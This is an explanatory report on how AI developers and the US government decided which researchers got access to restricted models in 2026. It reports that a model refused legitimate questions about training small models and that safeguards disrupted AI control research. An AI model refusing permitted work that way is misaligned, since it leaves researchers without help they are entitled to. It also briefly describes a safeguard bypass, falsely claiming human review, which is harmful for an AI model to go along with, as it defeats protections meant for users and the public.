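# Who should decide which researchers get access to dangerous AI systems

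## What is privileged access, and why must somebody choose who gets it?

Privileged access is access to an AI model, or to parts or versions of it, that the general public does not have. These are mostly large language models, programs that can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train them on enormous quantities of text. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without supervision. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but those with the strongest models usually keep the weights on their own servers. Customers then use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

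Until recently, nearly anyone could buy access to the strongest commercial models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but did not offer it to the public. Nature's news feature *Too dangerous to release* reported that the company said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and that it gave about 50 trusted organisations access. OpenAI released a restricted cybersecurity model a week later. The one precedent was GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, whose full version OpenAI held back in February 2019 and released that November. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that security experts agreed Mythos's capabilities mattered, though some doubted the most alarming claims.

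In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5*. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, meaning training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep that division, so privileged access now often means access to the same underlying model the public uses, with some of its safeguards off.

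### Why developers hold models back, and what that costs

Developers most often cite misuse as their reason for restricting access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the public model, lists far-reaching cyberattacks and dangerous bioweapons as possible uses of the model's skills. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software helps whoever asked, whether they want to fix the flaw or exploit it. Restricting access gives defenders a head start. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told *Nature* that equal access for all could help attackers first.

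Theft matters because safeguards last only as long as the developer controls the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, points out that nobody can recall weights once they are out, and that anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away at little cost.

Rivals can also copy a model without stealing it, by training a weaker model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from the company's models. These figures come from the company that was targeted, which also uses them to argue for export controls. It lists educational accounts and security research programmes among the routes that impostors exploited most, so a generous access scheme for academics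 also gives competitors a way in.

Keeping outsiders away also creates problems. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of his work, that no company working alone can understand the safety problems of a very large model or convince users that it has dealt with them. Outside testers bring methods that the company's staff lack, and they can notice when a developer has reported only its best results. Only people with access can check a claim that a model is too dangerous to share. *Nature* observes that researchers without access to Mythos can hardly tell whether Anthropic's fears about it are well founded.

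### Structured access

The usual compromise is structured access, which Shevlane (2022) named in *Structured Access*. People use a model through a controlled service that can limit, monitor and withdraw use, and the developer never hands over the model itself.

He starts by observing that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool. A developer who shares only the file, or part of it, gives people either too little or too much. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was sometimes offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. Recipients can also pass the information on, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer who instead lets researchers use the model without giving them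 the file can limit what they do with it and withdraw access later.

Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. The developer can build them into the software, such as by training the model to refuse, or apply them through procedures, such as checking who users are and what they want. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building an unrestricted copy. Both kinds work far better when the model stays on the developer's machines, where staff can monitor requests and cut off an account.

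Shevlane grants that structured access, on its own, concentrates power in the developer's hands. But he argues that publishing the weights would give each user freedom to use the technology without giving anyone a say in how others use it, and that a company can hand its decisions about access to another body or have them regulated. Structured access is therefore a way of sharing a model, and it leaves open who should decide who gets access.

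### The kinds of access

"Access" can mean very different things. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts types of access by what the researcher does: sample the model's answers, train it further, inspect its workings, modify them, or read about how the developer made it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by depth, from "black box", where the researcher can only ask questions and read the answers, through "grey box" to "white box", where the researcher can see everything.

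Sending prompts is the shallowest kind of access, and much research needs nothing more. Academics tested how truthful GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, was just by asking it questions through the API. But no one can try every possible input, and prompting alone has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour.

Output probabilities show more than the answer does. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each it gives every candidate token a score. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

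P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A researcher whose access includes the scores can supply the text and read off its probability in one pass. This works only for a fixed wording, and a harmful answer may have countless wordings, so sampling is still useful. Developers worry that the scores leak trade secrets, because researchers have used them to work out parts of a model's size and architecture.

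Fine-tuning means training the model further on data the researcher chooses. Researchers need to do this to find out whether a model has a dormant dangerous ability, or whether a little extra training undoes its good behaviour. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said their project would have been impossible without fine-tuning, because it was entirely about how fine-tuning changed the model.

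Some researchers need a version of a model with fewer safeguards, called a "helpful-only" model. If a tester asks an ordinary model for help with a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have helped, which is what a test of dangerous capabilities has to measure. Fewer safeguards also make misuse easier, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious tester could use such a version for a real cyberattack.

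Inspecting the internals means watching the numbers that pass through the model as it works (its activations) and sometimes changing them midway. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers, do this to look for patterns such as those that accompany lying. Giving them this access is close to handing over the model, because, as Bucknall and Trager note, someone with full access to the activations can approximately reconstruct the weights. To avoid this, Shevlane suggests that researchers send their analysis software to the developer, who would run it and return the results.

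The last kind of access is having the model's weights. A security researcher studying what a thief could do with a model can simulate the theft most closely by working on a copy, since a thief could retrain it without limits and with no one watching. Many other researchers use downloadable models because no service yet offers the same freedom. An interviewee who works on interpretability said that for now "you'd need everything", but hoped that an API might be enough one day.

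Deeper access on this list is not always more dangerous, so depth alone can't determine which requests to allow. Charnock and colleagues class the version without safeguards as black-box access because its user only sends prompts, yet it is the version a would-be poisoner would ask for. A researcher who watches the activations of a fully safeguarded model has much deeper access but gets less help with a poison. The main risk in that case is loss of the model.

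### What researchers lacked in 2023, and since

Bucknall and Trager's study is the most systematic look at what researchers need, but it is now dated. In April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4's release, they collected safety research that five AI laboratories had published since 2020, added papers that cited it, and ended up with 66 papers. For each paper, they recorded which model the researchers had studied and how they had accessed it. They then interviewed 12 researchers.

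Researchers' employers largely determined which models they could study. Of 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used models that their own organisation had built. Of 18 academic papers, one did so, ten used downloadable models, five used an API, and two used a mix of sources. None of the 19 papers on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, depended on an API, presumably because about three quarters of them involved fine-tuning. The search started from company publications, which tilts the sample towards insiders, so the figure of 26 does not represent the whole field. A count of published papers also leaves out research that nobody did.

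Seven of the study's 12 interviewees, all academics, said they chose projects based on the access they had, and some had dropped projects for lack of it. Eight complained of missing information about the models. The study cites one writer who explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming its makers had trained it with human ratings, and who learned after publication that they had not. But researchers who tested models from the outside said prompts were enough for much of their work, at least for now.

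Later work casts more doubt on that last finding. Charnock and colleagues hold that prompts alone cannot give high confidence about dangerous abilities, and they report that outside evaluators often still get little else, though some now also see the model's written-out reasoning. They say testers lack time as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outsiders had about a week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names some bodies that have had deeper access, including the American and British government institutes for testing AI and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, but finds that access generally still depends on the developer's discretion. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, despite the deeper access it had been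 given before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The academics of 2023 wanted to do more than send prompts, but they could usually at least do that with the models they wanted to study. Outsiders without approval cannot send prompts to the most restricted models of 2026.

### Studying a model and using one

Most of the older literature covers only researchers who study the model itself. Other researchers want to use the model as a tool, such as a biologist designing proteins or an engineer looking for flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

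Researchers who study a model need different things from researchers who use one as a tool. Someone studying a model may want its internals, earlier versions from partway through training, and a promise that the developer will not replace it during an experiment. Often a small or outdated model will do. Someone using a model wants the strongest one, in quantity and without refusals, and has no interest in how it works inside. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out, certain requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity went automatically to a weaker model. This doesn't affect a scientist studying a different model, but a chemist who hoped to use Fable 5 can lose its help when the chemistry gets hard.

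The two purposes sometimes overlap. Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities are studying the model, but they need it at full strength with its safeguards off. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees also mentioned research on abilities that appear only in the largest models, so smaller models can't be used instead.

Access for study and access for use also benefit different people. Findings from studying a model are useful to everyone who relies on it, including the developer's critics. Access for use gives its holder an advantage over those who lack it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised the prospect that organisations with restricted models will do research and build products that others cannot match. Whoever chooses should therefore know which kind of access is being requested, because refusing access for study can leave the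 public ignorant, and granting access for use can favour some competitors over others.

### Danger and scarcity

A developer may also turn someone away because of the computing costs and staff time involved, even when it isn't worried about misuse. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens of output, the 30,000 tries described above would cost about $600 if each answer ran to 500 tokens. A study of a hundred such behaviours would cost $60,000 without repeating any runs. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager in 2023 that experiments big enough for statistical significance got expensive unless OpenAI supplied credits. Deeper access also takes up scarce staff time, because it needs secure systems, legal agreements and someone at the company to answer questions. Charnock and colleagues count this strain as one of the two main obstacles, alongside security.

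Danger and scarcity call for different judgements. If the reason for limiting access is danger, the decision depends on whether this person, with this security, can be trusted with this version, and a refusal should stand even if the developer has computers to spare. If the reason is scarcity, an entirely trustworthy applicant can still lose because somebody else's project was better or came first. More money can fix the shortage but does not reduce the danger. A developer that simply declines need not give its reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was danger, scarcity, or a worry that the applicant might embarrass the company or help a rival.

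### One applicant, five requests

Imagine a virologist with a laboratory of six at a mid-sized university.

A researcher who wants to check whether the public version of a model gives sound advice on laboratory safety can open an account and pay the bill, and nobody has to decide whether she gets access.

Next, the researcher wants to test whether the model could coach an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus, so she needs a version without the biology safeguards. A few hundred prompts cost next to nothing, so scarcity is hardly a reason to restrict her access. But if the model can do it, her transcripts amount to a manual, and somebody has to ask who she is, where she will keep them and who else in the laboratory can read them.

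Then she asks for the same version to speed up a year of vaccine work. The danger lasts longer and involves more people. The computing bill may be large, and if the developer pays it, she competes with every other laboratory that has a good use for the computing time. She may need only the safeguards that block her topic turned off.

Her fourth idea is to find where the model stores its knowledge of toxins, so that developers could remove it. She needs access to the model's internals but hardly any answers about toxins, so the main worry becomes that someone could steal the model. The developer could run her software itself and send her the results, which would take an engineer's time. An older model might work as well.

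Finally, she asks to keep the weights on the university's own servers. Once the weights are there, the developer loses every control it had, and her honesty matters less than whether the university can keep out a determined thief.

She is equally trustworthy in all five cases, so checking only her identity and record would lead to the same decision each time. That decision would be wrong in at least some of them.

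### Who might choose

There are five candidates for the job:

- The developer, which makes most of these decisions today.
- A government, which can overrule the developer, as the United States did in June 2026 when it temporarily barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- A mixed review board that judges proposals one by one, with seats for companies, academics, officials and civil society. Bucknall and Trager floated a board independent of the company's own research.
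- Accredited institutions, meaning universities or institutes that somebody has approved in advance to grant access to their own researchers and to answer for them.
- Nobody, which in practice means that the developer either publishes the weights or shuts every outsider out.

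## How do AI companies choose researchers now?

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos. Its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, with up to $100 million of free usage. Competing with Anthropic was not enough alone to disqualify an organisation, since Google was a launch partner. In June, Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*).

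In October Anthropic replaced the hand-picked list with an application process. It merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and added the Mythos models to that program, which until then had only loosened the cybersecurity safeguards on weaker models.

The newest of these, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who apply through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Access is much wider than in September, when Anthropic limited the previous version to a set of American organisations, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Individuals on ordinary paid plans can now apply for cybersecurity access. In late November, Anthropic added a route for American public-sector security teams through a government version of Amazon's cloud, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*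 (2026).

### Three levels of cybersecurity access

Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.2 but differ in how much their safeguards allow.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, and building the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
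| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target for a reply | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model. Organisations also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys every seven days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) adds that individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

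Red Team Access requires background checks, devices the organisation controls and proof of competence. The proof required depends on the applicant. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or a redacted contract or test report. Anthropic lists four kinds of applicant: in-house attack teams, established testing firms, smaller testing firms and government teams. A university can apply as an organisation, but a university laboratory doesn't fit any of the four if it wants to measure how well the model attacks and has no particular system to protect.

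The choice of tier matters a great deal, as a test reported by Help Net Security shows. Anthropic had its Opus 5.5 model attempt ten simulated multi-stage attacks five times each. Without the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access isn't meant for attacks, so the safeguards were largely working as intended when they stopped those 46. But a lone researcher who wants to know how dangerous the model is can't avoid them, because individuals can't apply for the higher tiers.

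Any cybersecurity applicant who meets Anthropic's requirements can in principle get access. Anthropic doesn't rank applicants or score the scientific value of their work, which makes sense if the reason for limiting access is danger.

A refused applicant keeps access to the public models and any lower tier they qualified for, and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic doesn't promise an explanation or describe an appeal process. It advises people to reapply with stronger evidence, which is hard to do without knowing what was weak about the original evidence. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

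The original Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without reapproval for the models they already used. New applicants to that tier must prove their authority to test critical systems, explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, and then wait for a review with no deadline.

OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios reported in June that the leading developers were converging on this way of selling their most cyber-capable models.

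### Biology, and free credits

The cybersecurity programme leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic handles those through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program had enrolled its first participants by September, and researchers can now apply. Anthropic gives participants a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and keeps all the other safeguards on.

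OpenAI puts more weight on the applicant's employer. Its *Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of OpenAI's services to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before deciding whether to grant access, and it acknowledges that its standard safeguards hinder some beneficial research. An independent biologist would struggle to qualify for the first programme and is not eligible for the second.

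The virologist from the previous section would probably get access for her vaccine project, which is the kind of work these programmes exist for. Her plan to test whether a model could coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus is a much worse fit, because safeguards might block the answers she needs even for professionals. None of the programmes covers her last two requests, for the model's internals and for its weights, because they offer only a model on the company's servers with fewer blocks.

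Programmes that hand out free usage have limited money, so they choose researchers differently. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives successful applicants up to $20,000 in credits for six months. Anthropic scores proposals on scientific merit, likely impact, feasibility and the team's credentials. Under the programme's rules, the highest-scoring eligible applications win if they pass a biosecurity assessment. Anthropic calls its decisions "final and binding" and doesn't reply individually to unsuccessful applicants. In October it announced partnerships with 20 funders, institutions and research groups (*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, 2026). Credits don't remove any safeguards, so a researcher who needs both free usage and fewer safeguards has to get approval for each separately.

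### Do connections help?

Critics objected to how companies choose researchers well before the first Mythos models. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report written for the consultancy AWO with support from the Mozilla Foundation, examined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. It drew on public documents and on interviews with researchers, mostly conducted in March and April 2024.

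Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that developers acted as gatekeepers, which let them favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. When developers invited outsiders to test models before release, the tests mostly covered risks the developers already cared about. Harrington and Vermeulen also doubted that the selection processes had enough staff or openness to earn trust. This is good evidence that companies could favour some research unfairly, but weaker evidence that they did, because showing that would require comparing accepted and rejected proposals, and only the companies have both.

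*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes. Researchers without connections might never hear back, or might be rejected without a reason. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and colleagues who evaluate AI systems. They were well placed to know, but they also had a stake in the matter, and nobody counted how many applicants with and without connections got in. The paper also suggests that some applicants heard nothing because the companies had a backlog of applications and had assigned few people to it.

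Developers also limit who can do research by suspending accounts. Testing a model's safeguards can look just like trying to misuse it, and leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended the accounts of researchers working in good faith, without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They propose that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits authorise researchers' accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Harrington and Vermeulen similarly found that few of the six developers had an adequate appeals process, and recommended a fast track for researchers.

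Some of this has improved. Anthropic's cybersecurity applicants can check their status online, and those applying to the two lower tiers have a target date for a reply. The company prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry of certified testers, which counts the same whether or not the applicant has a friend at the company. Someone with no contacts probably has a much better chance under these rules than in 2024. However, the credits programme still doesn't give unsuccessful applicants an answer, and certificates favour people who test systems for a living over academics, who may never have needed one.

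### The complaint from safety researchers

For Glasswing, Anthropic chose organisations whose software a great many people depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In mid-2026, AI safety researchers outside the companies, who had an obvious interest in the model, complained that this selection rule excluded them however careful they were. Even a research group with excellent security could not qualify if few people depended on its software.

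They complained mainly about access for using the models, and less about access for studying them. A developer's employees can work with its strongest models months before anyone else, and without many of the safeguards. If those models speed up research, the insiders pull ahead of the outsiders who are supposed to check their work. A delay of a few months put outsiders at little disadvantage when each model was only slightly better than the last, but the disadvantage grows as the improvements get bigger.

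One answer is that the rule suited its purpose. Glasswing was an emergency effort to repair important software before attackers got similar models, and safety researchers don't maintain that software. That explains why they weren't given priority, but not why they had no separate route to access, especially as there are few outside safety researchers compared with the staff of the organisations that did get access.

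Another answer was that safety researchers didn't need Mythos, because refusals by the public models rarely got in their way. Several researchers disagreed. Some said that cybersecurity safeguards had disrupted their work on AI control, which tests whether monitoring and restrictions can stop a model that is trying to do harm. Others said that Fable 5 had refused to help with questions about training models, even very small ones. But one researcher had used Fable for about two million tokens of work on the internals of small models without any trouble. These are individual anecdotes, mostly from Fable 5's first weeks, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was. The safeguards have become more precise since then. Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60 per cent less often with Fable 5.1. It also said that its biology safeguards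 fired 85 per cent less often on harmless basic questions, but neither figure covers refusals to help with AI research.

A few evaluators get more access than the public. METR, for example, said that OpenAI let it test a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before the model's release. That helps METR study the model, but doesn't help a safety group that wants a strong model for its everyday research. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for future access also has a reason to keep quiet about the access it didn't get.

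The October programme solves part of the problem. A control researcher with a record in computer security can now apply for Defense Access and may get Mythos 5.2. A safety researcher without that record has a weaker case. Anthropic adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards for people in the programme, so joining doesn't help a safety researcher whose questions about training set off a different safeguard.

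### The case for letting the developer choose

The developer knows more about the model than anyone else. It can test what each tier allows by running the same attacks with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5. It can also see what happens after approval. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and it can cut off an account when it finds some. An outside committee could approve a careful proposal, but it would need the developer's records to check whether the researcher had followed it.

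The developer also takes much of the blame if something goes wrong, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. If an approved user attacks a hospital, people will ask why the company approved them, but if the company refuses a researcher who would have found a serious flaw in the model, nobody will know. If an approved researcher does find a flaw, the company gets bad publicity. A company that follows these incentives will probably refuse too often, and it will be most tempted to refuse its critics.

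Speed is the best argument for letting companies choose researchers, at least in an emergency. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before Anthropic announced the project. Between April and July the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems, according to the company figures that Help Net Security reported. If a new committee had spent those months agreeing on its rules, many of those flaws would have stayed hidden for longer. A different list of partners might have found as many, though, so the number isn't evidence that Anthropic chose well.

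But acting fast meant that one company handed out a commercial advantage without anyone else's agreement. Axios described selective access as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Competitors that weren't on the list had no published procedure for applying.

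### Binding the developer to a published procedure

Under a Responsible Access Policy, the developer would still decide who gets access, but it would have to publish a procedure and follow it. The name echoes responsible scaling policies, in which developers commit in advance to specific safeguards for given levels of capability. An access policy would likewise set out in advance who may apply for which version of a model, what the company checks and how it decides.

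Anthropic publishes the tiers, requirements and reply times for its cybersecurity programme, which deals fairly well with the complaint about unanswered applications. The simplest addition would be reasons for refusals. Full explanations could teach impostors, who are a real problem for these companies, how to pass next time. But a company could safely tell most applicants which of a few reasons applied: it couldn't confirm their identity, their security was too weak, their purpose was outside the programme, or it had no capacity. An applicant refused for lack of capacity could then look for money or wait.

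Favouritism is harder to deal with. A refused applicant can cite published criteria, but terms such as "credible" or "well-governed" are vague enough to let a company favour its friends. To check whether a company follows its own policy, an outsider would have to compare accepted and refused applications, including those from the company's critics. Even published totals, broken down by type of applicant and reason for refusal, would be better than the impressions researchers had to rely on in 2024. Appeals would also help if someone other than the original reviewer heard them.

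A procedure would have done little to help the safety researchers, because they objected to Anthropic's selection rule itself. Anthropic said openly that it chose organisations with critical software, and it seems to have applied that rule consistently. A company that promises to follow its published criteria still writes those criteria and can change them when its interests change.

When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it seemed to recognise a limit to acting alone. It wrote that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might be ideal for running this kind of large-scale security work in the medium term, but it didn't say that such a body should choose who gets the models. Six months later, Anthropic moved Glasswing into its own verification programme.

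## What happened when governments took over part of the choice?

In June, the American government began deciding who could use Anthropic's strongest models, and soon afterwards OpenAI's. This came between Anthropic's hand-picked list in April and its application process in October.

Government scientists were already testing unreleased models by then. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does this under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Rozen and Godoy reported in a Reuters guide to these reviews that work with CAISI had exposed ways around Anthropic's safeguards, such as falsely telling a model that a human had reviewed the request.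 Anthropic said it had fixed these weaknesses. At this stage the government was another outside tester and had no say over who else got access.

### A voluntary order

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the scheme covered. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" received it. The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

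Under the order, the partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A university might fit the first purpose, but the section on access mentions researchers only as possible recipients of agencies' test results. An organisation left off the list can't use the order to challenge the decision, because a standard closing clause rules out any right enforceable in court.

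The same section states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, but this limits only what officials can do under that section. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, which lets the government stop sensitive technology from reaching foreigners.

### The ban on foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and took effect at once. It barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

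The ban was much broader for research than it may sound, because Fable 5 was the public version. The directive would have kept a foreign doctoral student at an American university from using it even to edit a literature review, while her supervisor, if American, could have continued to use it. In practice neither could use it, because Anthropic had no way to tell foreign users from American ones.

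The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

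Anthropic wanted its product back, but at least one outsider who looked at the evidence agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The government may have had other intelligence, but it hasn't published any, and the public evidence for the ban is weak.

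### Two lists in one day

The government restored access for some users on 26 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The approval covered more than 100 American organisations, including large corporations and government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Earlier that month, about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing. Techzine reported that foreign employees of the approved organisations could use the model without an export licence, while the June restrictions still applied to other organisations.

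For a few days, some people could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could use Fable 5, the safer version. This makes sense if officials trusted the people on their list more than they trusted Fable 5's safeguards. The arrangement didn't help academics who had been ordinary paying customers.

OpenAI announced its own restricted release the same day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, would start with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *The Federal Gate* (Park, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", whereas the announcement could mean only that OpenAI passed on the names. There were about 20 customers, and OpenAI didn't name them.

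OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said in the same announcement that government approval of this sort shouldn't become "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyberdefenders and partners abroad. Techzine reported that Altman accepted thorough safety testing before a wide release but didn't think the government should also decide which organisations got access.

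Both restrictions were short. Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the ban. DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened to the public on 9 July, after CAISI evaluated it and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick had been involved in the approval (Quartz, 2026). Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations at that point.

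### Gold Eagle, and rules that few people have read

The June order also called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The administration launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. CNBC then reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that, according to one person familiar with the matter, Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. CNBC also reported, again citing one person, that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner that received a future release.

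The White House denied that it approves releases. An official told CNBC that any testing or meetings were "voluntary" and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". CNBC's sources were anonymous, and the order describes no role for the clearinghouse in granting access, so the official was right on paper. But OpenAI agreed to its restricted release two weeks after the government took a rival's main product off the market in an evening, so it had a strong reason to agree to a request. Insurance Journal (2026) had already concluded in June that the administration was creating the licensing regime it had promised not to.

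The 60 days for designing the voluntary scheme ended at the start of August. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the resulting framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Companies that know the rules can design their releases around them, while smaller competitors have to guess what the rules are.

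Joining the list of partners had become one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. But nobody outside the administration knew how the programme worked, so companies that wanted to join couldn't find out what would qualify them.

### Where this leaves researchers in December 2026

The export controls are gone, and foreign organisations can get the newest restricted model. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Data Ingenious, an Indian email and software company, announced its access on 21 November. The company had gone through Anthropic's verification programme but didn't disclose its tier. American agencies are customers as well as gatekeepers. Their security teams now use Mythos 5.2 through a government cloud,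 which is also the first place where approved customers may use the model on data covered by American arms-export rules, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

The government's most visible remaining role with Mythos is reviewing applications to Anthropic's Specialized Access tier alongside the company. It's unclear whether officials still approve the partners who get other new models early.

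Public information also doesn't show whether any university or independent safety researcher has ever been on a government-approved list. Anthropic described those on its June list as cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and OpenAI's 20 customers remain unnamed. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol early, but there is no public record of whether it was one of the 20. If a safety group had been refused access, it would have had trouble finding out whether the company or the government made that decision.

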